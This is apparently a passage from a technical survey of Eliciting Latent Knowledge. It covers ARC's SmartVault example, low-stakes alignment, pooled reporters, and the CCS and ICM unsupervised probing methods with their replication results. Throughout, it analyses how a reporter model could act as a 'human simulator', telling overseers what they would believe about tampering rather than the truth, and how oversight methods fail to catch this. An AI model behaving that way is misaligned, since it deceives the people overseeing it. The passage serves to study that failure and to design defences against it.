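$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}F(s,c_k)=0.05.$$

But in both cases the number that training makes smaller is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_H+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2\big].$$

The tolerant developer runs the same program ARC would have run, takes the same gradient steps and, in the twentieth world, ends up with the same human simulator. The 5% does not appear in $J$ and only affects whether the developer is willing to use the result.

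Tolerating failure in 5% of the worlds can allow a training loss that ARC would have rejected, but it wouldn't help if every known loss failed in most of them.

### Rare wrong answers

The baseline's loss is already an average over inputs, so a developer who tolerates rare errors doesn't need a new formula. The hard part is choosing which inputs to average over. The direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on questions that people can label correctly, but the human simulator's error rate on other questions depends heavily on how the vault picks its plans.

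Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans the SmartVault considers would fake the footage perfectly, and the human simulator is wrong only about those. Over all plans, the simulator is right 99.99% of the time. But the vault searches for the plan with the best-looking footage. If it considers a million plans, 100 are perfect fakes. If only 50 honest plans produce equally good-looking footage, and the vault picks at random among these 150, it carries out a fake two times out of three. The average over plans the vault carries out is the one that matters to the diamond's owner, and on those plans the simulator is right only one time in three.

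How many errors an owner can tolerate also depends on how much harm each one does. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Then only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. They don't have to anticipate every tricky case, because although the system may behave badly for a while when the inputs change, retraining corrects it before the harm adds up.

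Christiano gives a formal version. The AI makes $T$ decisions, $\rho$ is the most that any one of them can change the expected utility, and $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to come within

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}\big)$$

of the total utility that an aligned model would have achieved, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Take that factor to be 1 and let $\rho=1$ and $k=10$. After 10,000 decisions the shortfall is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is at most 10,000, which is only 0.01 per decision.

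To argue that training can reach this goal, Christiano defines $U_t(y)$ as the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves like an aligned model from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^{*}$ the aligned model's. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour at the next step, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^{*})$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total shortfall is

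$$\sum_t\big[U_t(y_t^{*})-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Gradient descent can keep this kind of sum small when a model learns from data as it arrives. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument for them.

The argument starts by supposing that developers can calculate $U_t$ exactly, so that they have "a perfect objective". Christiano chose the low-stakes case because it separates finding a good objective from making sure that a model pursues it reliably, and he wanted to work on finding the objective first. This relaxation therefore assumes the objective that ELK lacks. He expects that defining a good objective will require something like "knowing what the model knows".

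Suppose the SmartVault guards thousands of cheap items in a chain of shops. One theft costs little, and if a stock count later exposes it, the developers can add the case to their data with the correct label. But if nobody finds out, they will retrain on the mistaken label, and the low stakes won't help. Christiano acknowledges that feedback on some decisions may take years, and would then settle for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation. He also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe, because even a world full of safeguards against sudden change could get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

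A reader commenting under the post says that the low-stakes problem is solved, and with it most of the problem of finding a good objective. The reader doesn't name a technique that gives correct answers to questions people can't check, and Christiano's argument depends on having one.

The original vault holds one diamond, so it is a high-stakes case. A thief needs to succeed only once, and retraining afterwards won't bring the diamond back. If each decision carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible error, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. Christiano roughly divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and when he wrote the post he didn't quite know how to formulate the second.

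### Most predictors

Someone who claims a strategy works for 95% of predictors has to say how likely each predictor is. Suppose a strategy fails only when the predictor is very large and tidy. One developer accepts the strategy because they think there is a 2% chance of getting such a predictor, while another thinks the chance is 40% and rejects it. Even if they agree about every verdict in ARC's game, they may have no way to settle this disagreement, because it concerns networks nobody has trained yet.

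The probabilities needed to average over failure cases depend on facts about neural networks that Christiano, in *My research methodology*, wants to avoid relying on. The Alignment Research Center doesn't supply these probabilities. Its call for proposals says only that its failure cases "may or may not come up in practice".

Before training begins, there is an exact distribution over networks, because developers set the starting parameters randomly. ARC's more recent paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with calculations whose parameters are also random, which makes them more like freshly initialised networks than trained ones. Training changes the parameters in ways that depend on the data and the architecture, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution for a future predictor.

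Even with a distribution $p$ over predictors $\phi$, the obvious new loss would be a bad one. A developer might train a single reporter to work with all of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\big[J(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

This average would favour the human simulator, because a direct translator normally works with only one predictor. ARC's specificity penalty favours the direct translator instead. The developer would have to train a separate reporter for each predictor, and would then be minimising the original $J$ again.

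#### When a worst case equals an average

A developer might hope to avoid choosing $p$ by using the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It connects worst cases with averages. Suppose the builder has a finite list of strategies and may choose among them at random, using strategy $s$ with probability $q(s)$. Suppose there is also a finite list of worlds. Then

$$\min_q\max_c\sum_s q(s)F(s,c)\;=\;\max_p\min_s\sum_c p(c)F(s,c).$$

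The left side is the lowest failure rate that the builder can guarantee in every world. The right side is the average failure rate of the best single strategy when the worlds have the probabilities that make this rate highest. Statisticians call those probabilities the *least favourable distribution*.

The table shows failure rates for two penalties in three invented worlds, which differ in what direct translation requires. In one world, translation is complex but quick, like finding one entry in an enormous lookup table. In another, it is simple but slow, like applying a short rule to every variable in a huge net. In the third, it is both complex and slow.

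| | Complex but quick | Simple but slow | Complex and slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Time penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without the last world, each penalty still always fails in one of the remaining two, but a builder who chooses between the penalties by coin toss fails only half the time in either world. The least favourable distribution gives each of these worlds a probability of one half, and under it each penalty also fails half the time, so both sides of the equation are 0.5.

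The equality depends on the builder being allowed to choose a penalty by flipping a coin. A builder who must commit to one penalty has a worst-case failure rate of 1, while the right side of the equation is still 0.5. If there are infinitely many strategies or worlds, the equality needs further mathematical conditions.

If we include the last world again, the least favourable distribution gives it all the probability because it defeats both penalties, and both sides become 1. The Alignment Research Center set its contestants this kind of test when it asked for strategies that work in a world with all nine features it listed.

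ARC wants a failure rate of zero. Choosing a strategy at random doesn't help, because a random mixture never fails only if every strategy in it never fails. For finite lists, a strategy meets ARC's standard exactly when its average failure rate is zero under a distribution that gives every world some probability. Any positive probabilities will do, so the developer doesn't need to know the true ones. But if the developer tolerates a 5% risk of failure, the probabilities matter again.

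The theorem changes a worst case into an average of verdicts. Both sides contain $F$, but neither contains the reporter's parameters $\theta$, whereas in adversarial training the quantity being maximised is already a loss that depends on $\theta$. To find the least favourable distribution, a developer would also need the verdict on every strategy in every world, and might have to start again whenever someone thought of a new strategy.

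The theorem could be more useful for proving that ELK is hard. The right side can never exceed the left, even where the two aren't equal. If someone found a distribution of worlds under which every strategy fails at least 30% of the time, no builder could guarantee a failure rate below 30%, even by choosing strategies at random. Such a distribution would be a milder version of the hard case that Christiano would count as a success.

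### Most training runs

ARC counts a bad reporter against a strategy if training could plausibly produce it. A more lenient rule would ask how often training does produce it. Write $\omega$ for the random numbers used in a run, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, and $\theta_\omega$ for the reporter that results. The maximum over plausible reporters then becomes a probability:

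$$G(s,c)=\Pr_\omega\big[B(\theta_\omega,c)=1\big].$$

Developers do have the distribution here, because they draw the random numbers themselves. In a coded world with a record of the truth, they could train the reporter repeatedly and count the failures. A strategy that fails in 5% of runs has slightly less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of 59 independent runs. So 59 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the failure rate in that world is below 5%.

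All of those runs would minimise the same $J$. In the real vault, the developers would have no record of the truth and couldn't tell which runs had gone wrong. The measured rate would also apply only to a predictor like the one in the coded world, so the developers would again have to choose probabilities for predictors.

A 5% failure rate can also mean either that every run fails in one world out of twenty, or that in every world, one run out of twenty fails. Suppose a developer trains three reporters and needs only one of them to be honest. In the first case, all three fail together 5% of the time, so the extra runs don't help. In the second case, if the runs fail independently, all three fail only $0.05^3$ of the time, or about once in 8,000 attempts.

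### Several reporters at once

For an emergency, Christiano and colleagues advise training many reporters and distrusting any plan if even one of them reports tampering. This advice depends on the reporters failing separately. A developer who relies on a single reporter needs it to be a direct translator, but with many reporters it is enough for one to report the tampering.

Suppose three reporters miss 5%, 10% and 20% of tampering. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case

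$$0.05\times0.10\times0.20=0.001$$

of the time, or 0.1%. But if the best reporter misses only cases that the other two also miss, the pool misses 5% and is no better than its best member. Between these extremes, the three might share a blind spot and fail independently outside it. The table keeps their individual miss rates the same throughout.

| How the reporters fail | Tampering that all three miss |
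|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% |
| Shared blind spot covering 1% of cases | about 1.1% |
| Shared blind spot covering 4% of cases | about 4.0% |
| Best reporter misses only what the others miss | 5% |

A shared blind spot covering 1% of cases makes the pool's miss rate about ten times as high. Adding a fourth reporter that misses 20% of tampering would cut the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.02% if the reporters' errors were independent, but with the blind spot the pool would still miss slightly more than 1%.

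Pooling also produces more false alarms. If the three reporters wrongly object to 1%, 2% and 3% of safe plans, together they may reject up to 6%. This is probably acceptable, since the vault has many plans to choose from. A thorough search through dangerous plans is a more serious problem. If the vault considers 1,000 tampering plans and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the pool, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

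#### Why human simulators share a blind spot

If the footage is a perfect fake, every human simulator reports the diamond as safe, whichever penalty was used to train it. If 5% of tampering exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows, a pool of any size made up entirely of human simulators will miss that entire 5%.

Christiano and colleagues would try to make the reporters' errors less alike. They would use labels from different people, who may make different mistakes, and a small amount of data prepared with extreme care. They would train some reporters on data chosen to avoid errors, and others on data made as hard as possible for a bad reporter. AI assistants would help people understand more of what happens in the vault. Some of the data would be new to the predictor, so it couldn't be sure what the human evaluators could do. These measures help when one person would notice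 what another misses, but not when everyone lacks the same knowledge.

The predictor can also make reporters fail together. Christiano and colleagues would vary the architectures, the optimisers and the definition of complexity, and would train reporters with many combinations of regularisers. One uses the penalty on late variables. Another combines specificity, complexity and time, with an adjustable balance between complexity and time. The balance between specificity and complexity must be exactly 1, presumably because the specificity penalty compares the parameters a reporter uses with those it saves in describing the predictor.

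In the invented worlds above, a pool of two reporters does better than the coin toss. The time penalty produces an honest reporter when translation is complex but quick, and the complexity penalty does when translation is simple but slow. The pool therefore never fails in either world, while the coin toss fails half the time in both. When translation is complex and slow, both penalties produce human simulators and the pool fails. A pool can pass even ARC's worst-case test if, in every plausible world, at least one of its reporters is honest.

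Some contestants suggested creating variety by showing each reporter a random selection of the predictor's internal values, or activations. Some selections might contain enough information for direct translation but too little for human simulation. The Alignment Research Center replied that if human simulators need far fewer activations than direct translators, almost every selection that allows translation may also allow simulation.

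A calculation with invented numbers shows how bad the odds can be. Let the direct translator need 1,000,000 particular activations and the human simulator 100 others, and include each activation independently with probability $r$. The chance of a selection that allows translation and blocks simulation is

$$r^{1{,}000{,}000}\big(1-r^{100}\big).$$

This probability is at most about 1 in 27,000, when $r$ is about 0.999999. The developer would therefore need tens of thousands of reporters to have a good chance of including one such selection. The number of reporters required grows in proportion to how many times more activations the translator needs, so the breaker can always push it past ARC's limit on computation.

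Christiano and colleagues think their emergency measures could plausibly work in practice on the mismatch between two nets and on other straightforward cases, but expect them to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that have learned to run their own optimisation processes. Without pooling, they would probably recommend something much more conservative. Given more time, they would also run experiments to find where each method works, and test proposals by training on weaker data and checking the results against evaluators' judgements that they had held back.

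#### Rewarding agreement or disagreement

None of this advice requires a joint loss. Each reporter trains on its own $J$, and the rule about alarms applies only when the reporters are in use. A developer could create a new loss by training the reporters together and rewarding them for agreeing. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if the pool already contains direct translators. Where training favors human simulators, the reward will usually benefit them more than direct translators.

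Suppose nine of ten reporters are human simulators and one is a direct translator. On perfectly faked footage, the simulators output "the diamond is safe" and the translator outputs "the diamond is gone". The alarm rule would stop the plan because of that one answer, while a loss that rewards agreement would train the translator to change its answer.

Rewarding disagreement also makes the alarm rule unreliable, because a reporter could reduce its loss by reporting tampering at random. A lone warning would then no longer be good evidence that anything had happened to the diamond.

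## Losses that reward consistent answers and use no labels

Because mistaken labels favour the human simulator, some researchers have tried to train reporters without labels. Their losses reward answers that are consistent with each other. The researchers hope that true answers will be consistent and that few other sets of answers will be. Unlike ARC's consistency penalty, these losses are complete, and people have minimised them on real language models.

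### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They note that ELK is a worst-case theoretical problem, but treat the task as an empirical one on which researchers can make progress with current models.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). One of them is true, but CCS has no record of which. It runs a language model on each text and stores the model's hidden state, a list of numbers from inside the network. The two hidden states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

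A small *probe* then acts as the reporter. It multiplies each number in the adjusted hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the text is true. Write $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for its outputs on the two texts. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, leaving the language model itself unchanged, to reduce

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

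The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the other term rewards confidence by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
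| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The program answers the question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. The top row gives 0.85, which means "Yes", and the bottom row gives 0.15, which means "No", but both rows have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, though they also describe how to determine this in principle without labels, using statements joined by "and".

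"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. Its averages exclude one model that had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The 4-point average gain over asking directly was uneven. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa.

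Another experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer to ELK. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting models to continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states seem to have still contained correct answers that the model no longer gave. It is less clear why the direct answers got worse, because a series of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect. The unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

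### Any feature can have the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is consistent in this way. Burns and colleagues had expected this of few features other than truth.

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with $p_i^+=h(q_i)$ and $p_i^-=1-h(q_i)$. The consistency term is

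$$\big[h(q_i)-\big(1-(1-h(q_i))\big)\big]^2=0,$$

and the confidence term is also zero, because either $h(q_i)$ or $1-h(q_i)$ is 0. The probe answers "Yes" to questions with an even number of letters, and no probe can have a lower loss.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for probes that aren't perfectly confident. Reversing a trained probe's answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. Their proof uses a corrected loss because the original slightly favours low probabilities, but the top and bottom rows of the table above show the same result for the original. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer and leaves the total loss at 0.05.

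The human simulator is one of these probes. Let $h$ be 1 when a person who has seen the footage would answer "Yes". Someone who believes the diamond is safe doesn't also believe that it is gone, so the person's answers are consistent and the loss is zero. ARC's breaker begins with a reporter whose answers are chosen to make the loss small, and by the theorem there is one such reporter for every way of answering the questions.

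Like most of the breaker's arguments, this one shows only that training *could* produce a bad reporter. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training may never find such a probe, and that the probe may not be able to compute the feature. A weighted sum of hidden-state values can detect an even number of letters only if the language model represents that fact in a suitable form. The feature that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, and it could be truth.

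The main experiments tested which feature training finds, using 50 probes trained from different random starting points on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On film reviews with ordinary prompts, CCS was good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Another test added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word every time.

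In a more realistic test, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In another test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It included examples of this but left her answer to the final question blank. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give about companies, but did well on other topics.

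These probes behave like the simulators in the breaker's stories, with Alice in place of the person watching the footage. Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation. In the film review test, for instance, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether Alice's word matches the final word of the prompt, without representing her beliefs.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the hidden states did contain the right answers. This partly meets ARC's requirement that the model have the right answer when its reporter gives a wrong one. The distraction didn't always work. With "Banana" and "Shed" added to a topic classification task, CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the distraction worked on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. A developer who tolerates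 some failures would want to know how often real data contain a feature more prominent than truth.

It is also unclear how much the loss contributes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. Applied to the differences between paired hidden states, it reached 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' tests, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts, which leaves truth as one of the few large differences between the two texts in each pair.

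In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to repair CCS by sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from its members. Prompts that end in "Banana" would form one cluster and those that end in "Shed" another, so the subtraction would remove the difference between them. This deals with distractions that split the data into visible groups.

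Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better consistency conditions will solve the problem. Representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and any of these sets of beliefs will pass a consistency test if it is coherent. Burns had suggested that only a few of a model's features would pass, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many to pass, though neither side has counted them.

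### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer idea of consistency. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them.

Suppose a dataset $D$ contains claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, such as "True" or "False". For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability it gives to the remaining label. The *mutual predictability* of the labels is the sum of the logarithms:

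$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

The sum is high if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up. One such rule is to label everything "True", so the program also counts logical contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "True". The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D),$$

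with $\alpha$ usually starting at 50.

Take two sums with two incompatible answers each, which makes four claims. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | $50\,\mathcal{P}$ | Contradictions | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers true, wrong answers false | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Correct for one sum, reversed for the other | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
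| Everything true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) The correct labelling easily beats the muddled one, but the trivial one scores higher still. Wen and colleagues found that in practice, too, maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so their program removes contradictions directly as it searches:

1. It labels a few examples, typically eight, at random.
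2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and uses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen, it may still keep the change, but with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. At the starting settings, a change that lowers $U$ by 10 survives 37% of the time.

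ICM uses coherence to search for labels, without gradient descent. The model is then trained on the finished labels by gradient descent, with an ordinary loss. CCS instead turns coherence directly into a training loss.

#### The faked footage again

ICM gives the direct translator and the human simulator different scores, which no loss based on checkable answers could do. In a set of 99 ordinary SmartVault cases and one perfect fake, the two reporters would label the ordinary cases identically, so their scores would differ mainly because of the fake. If the model assigns a 70% probability to "safe" for the fake after seeing the other 99 labels, the human simulator's label scores $\log 0.7\approx-0.36$ and the direct translator's scores $\log 0.3\approx-1.20$, so ICM would prefer the human simulator. If the model assigns "safe" a 30% probability, the preference reverses.

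The 99 labels fit both "the diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there". The score depends on which rule the model more readily infers, and nothing in $U$ makes it infer the first.

#### Results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models trained only to predict text. The tasks were checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and judging which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy after training the models on each set of labels. For CCS, it shows the accuracy of the best probe.

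| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The supplied labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each label came from a single human annotator and the standard of correctness was a majority vote among four people. The Alpaca result therefore shows that ICM can predict human opinion better than one person's labels do, but not that it finds facts people miss.

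The blog task is better evidence of that. Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, while ICM reached almost 80%, so its labels were clearly not simulations of the annotators. The model had presumably learned the relevant patterns from its training text, and the task description was enough to get it to use them.

In a further test, the researchers replaced ICM's labels with randomly corrupted ones of equal accuracy, and the models did worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are systematic, because they follow from how the model understands the concept.

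ICM can recover only concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning ones the model readily applies when it sees the task. Wen and colleagues tested this by inventing a reader who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun", then using ICM to label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate mentions of the sun with better poems.

#### An assistant trained without human labels

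The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to get high scores from it. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way, using production-quality human labels.

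A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus then graded both assistants. On average they did equally well, though the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. These grades measure agreement with the grading model's preferences. When the reward models themselves were checked against known answers, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. Its advantage was clear on two difficult test sets, where it was right 66% of the time and most of the other reward models were close to chance.

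These results are more modest than the original ones. When Anthropic announced the method in 2025, it reported that in experiments with the smaller Haiku models, the reward model trained without human labels beat the human-supervised one. The assistant trained with the label-free reward model also beat the one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

### Trouble reproducing the results

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried to repeat two of the experiments with the published code. Their co-author Fabien Roger had also worked on ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers told the group of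 similar problems.

Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would give good labels, but finding that point requires correct answers to compare the labels with. A developer using ICM where no correct answers exist would see only $U$ and could not tell from it that accuracy had collapsed.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM's results. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a *random* label worked almost as well as showing it several correctly labelled ones, presumably because the example conveys the format of the task. On Alpaca and GSM8K, they nearly matched training on correct labels by collecting the model's direct answers, removing contradictions, and training on the rest. ICM is also slow because it checks each new label against all the earlier ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while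 a simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Two flaws in the original experiments may make ICM look better than it is. The prompts ended in a stray space, which made the models somewhat worse at answering directly and so lowered the baseline. On TruthfulQA, the rule for spotting contradictions relied on the correct answers. It required several wrong answers to the same question to share a label, so if one was obviously false to the model, the program could infer that the others were too. Part of ICM's 90.9% may come from this leak.

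It is still unclear which part of ICM accounts for its results. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability and say that the consistency rules mainly prevent collapse. In a comment on the LessWrong post announcing the method, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, someone replicating ICM thought consistency was a much larger factor.

### Why coherent labels might be true ones

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model gives them. A more probable set has a shorter description in a code based on the model, so maximising coherence amounts to penalising complexity. For example, a set with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to describe, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about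 20.

This resembles ARC's complexity penalty, but it measures the complexity of the answers rather than of the reporter. The breaker's reply to that penalty also applies here. If what people would believe is easier to predict than what is true, the human simulator's answers have the shorter description.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a developer who also has $N$ correctly labelled examples. The developer chooses the answers $\pi$ that maximise accuracy on those examples minus

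$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 P(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $P$ is the probability from the model and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They show that the best $P$ to use is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available.

With $\delta=0.05$ and answers that take 100 bits to describe, the penalty is about 0.23 for 2,000 labelled examples. For 100 examples it is just over 1, which makes the guarantee empty because accuracy can't exceed 1. With no labels there is no bound, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when coherence alone is enough. The theory also assumes that a model trained on human writing approximates the truth well, which ELK puts in doubt. Such a model may do so for school maths but not for tampering that no human has ever described.

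The same gap matters where people disagree about whether correct answers exist. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements, partly because correct labels for them are difficult to build. A high score would show that the model's moral labels follow a pattern, but several moral outlooks could each produce such a pattern.

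### Tests with stronger distractions

Most of the favourable results come from datasets in which truth is prominent, true and false claims are about equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these conditions one at a time and tests CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. ICM needed too much compute to include, so the paper uses a related method that needs less. This method feeds a model's answers back to it as examples, and had produced labels of similar accuracy to ICM's.

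When the prompt for a maths problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a character is more salient to the model.

Another test used statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated. Some statements leaned left and others right, and this leaning did not correlate with accuracy. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. The only exceptions were some pools of PCA probes. Because the distraction was already in the data, this failure is better evidence about ordinary use than the failures with "Banana" and "Shed", which were added to the prompts.

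Methods without labels also did poorly when dangerous examples were rare or absent in training. The researchers trained probes on computer scripts of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether the probes ranked safe scripts above malicious ones. No method that learned from these unlabelled scripts ordered more than 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On maths problems, however, CCS did as well after training only on wrong solutions as after training on a balanced mixture, which surprised the researchers.

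The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good reporter would assign high confidence to its answers about the maths and low confidence to its answers about the opinions. All the methods assigned about the same confidence to both.

Pooling many probes sometimes helped, as did combining CCS with labelled questions from an easier task, but neither was reliable. In the discussion under Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one participant said they would be "pretty excited" about a method that solved 90% of the problem across realistic tests, for uses where 90% helps. This average-case standard allows losses like these, which developers can already minimise. On many tasks, the resulting answers are better than those the model gives when asked directly.

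Even that standard requires a developer to know how often the method fails. The developer can't tell this from the loss, because a probe for political leaning can have as low a loss as a probe for truth. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. Nobody has labelled examples of this to test on, so a method could fail unnoticed until the failure became catastrophic. To estimate the failure rate beforehand, developers need questions with known answers, and they have to argue that the unknown cases resemble the known ones.

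## Losses that use questions with known answers

In ARC's baseline proposal, developers train the reporter on questions with known answers, drawn from cases that people understand, and hope it stays honest on the rest. ARC analyzed this strategy only in theory, but several groups have since tried versions of it on language models. They tested their reporters on questions that would fool a supervisor but whose answers the researchers knew.

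To distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, researchers need a question whose answer they can check, that the simulated person would get wrong, and that the model can answer correctly. Such questions are hard to find. Questions about ordinary facts don't work because a human simulator gets them right too, and questions about undetected tampering in a real system don't work because nobody can check the answers. Researchers therefore plant an error or a secret in a model, so that they know something the simulated person doesn't.

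| Subject of the question | Can researchers mark the answer? | Would a human simulator get it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fact | Yes | No |
| Undetected tampering in a real system | No | Yes |
| A planted error or secret | Yes | Yes |

### Models taught to be wrong

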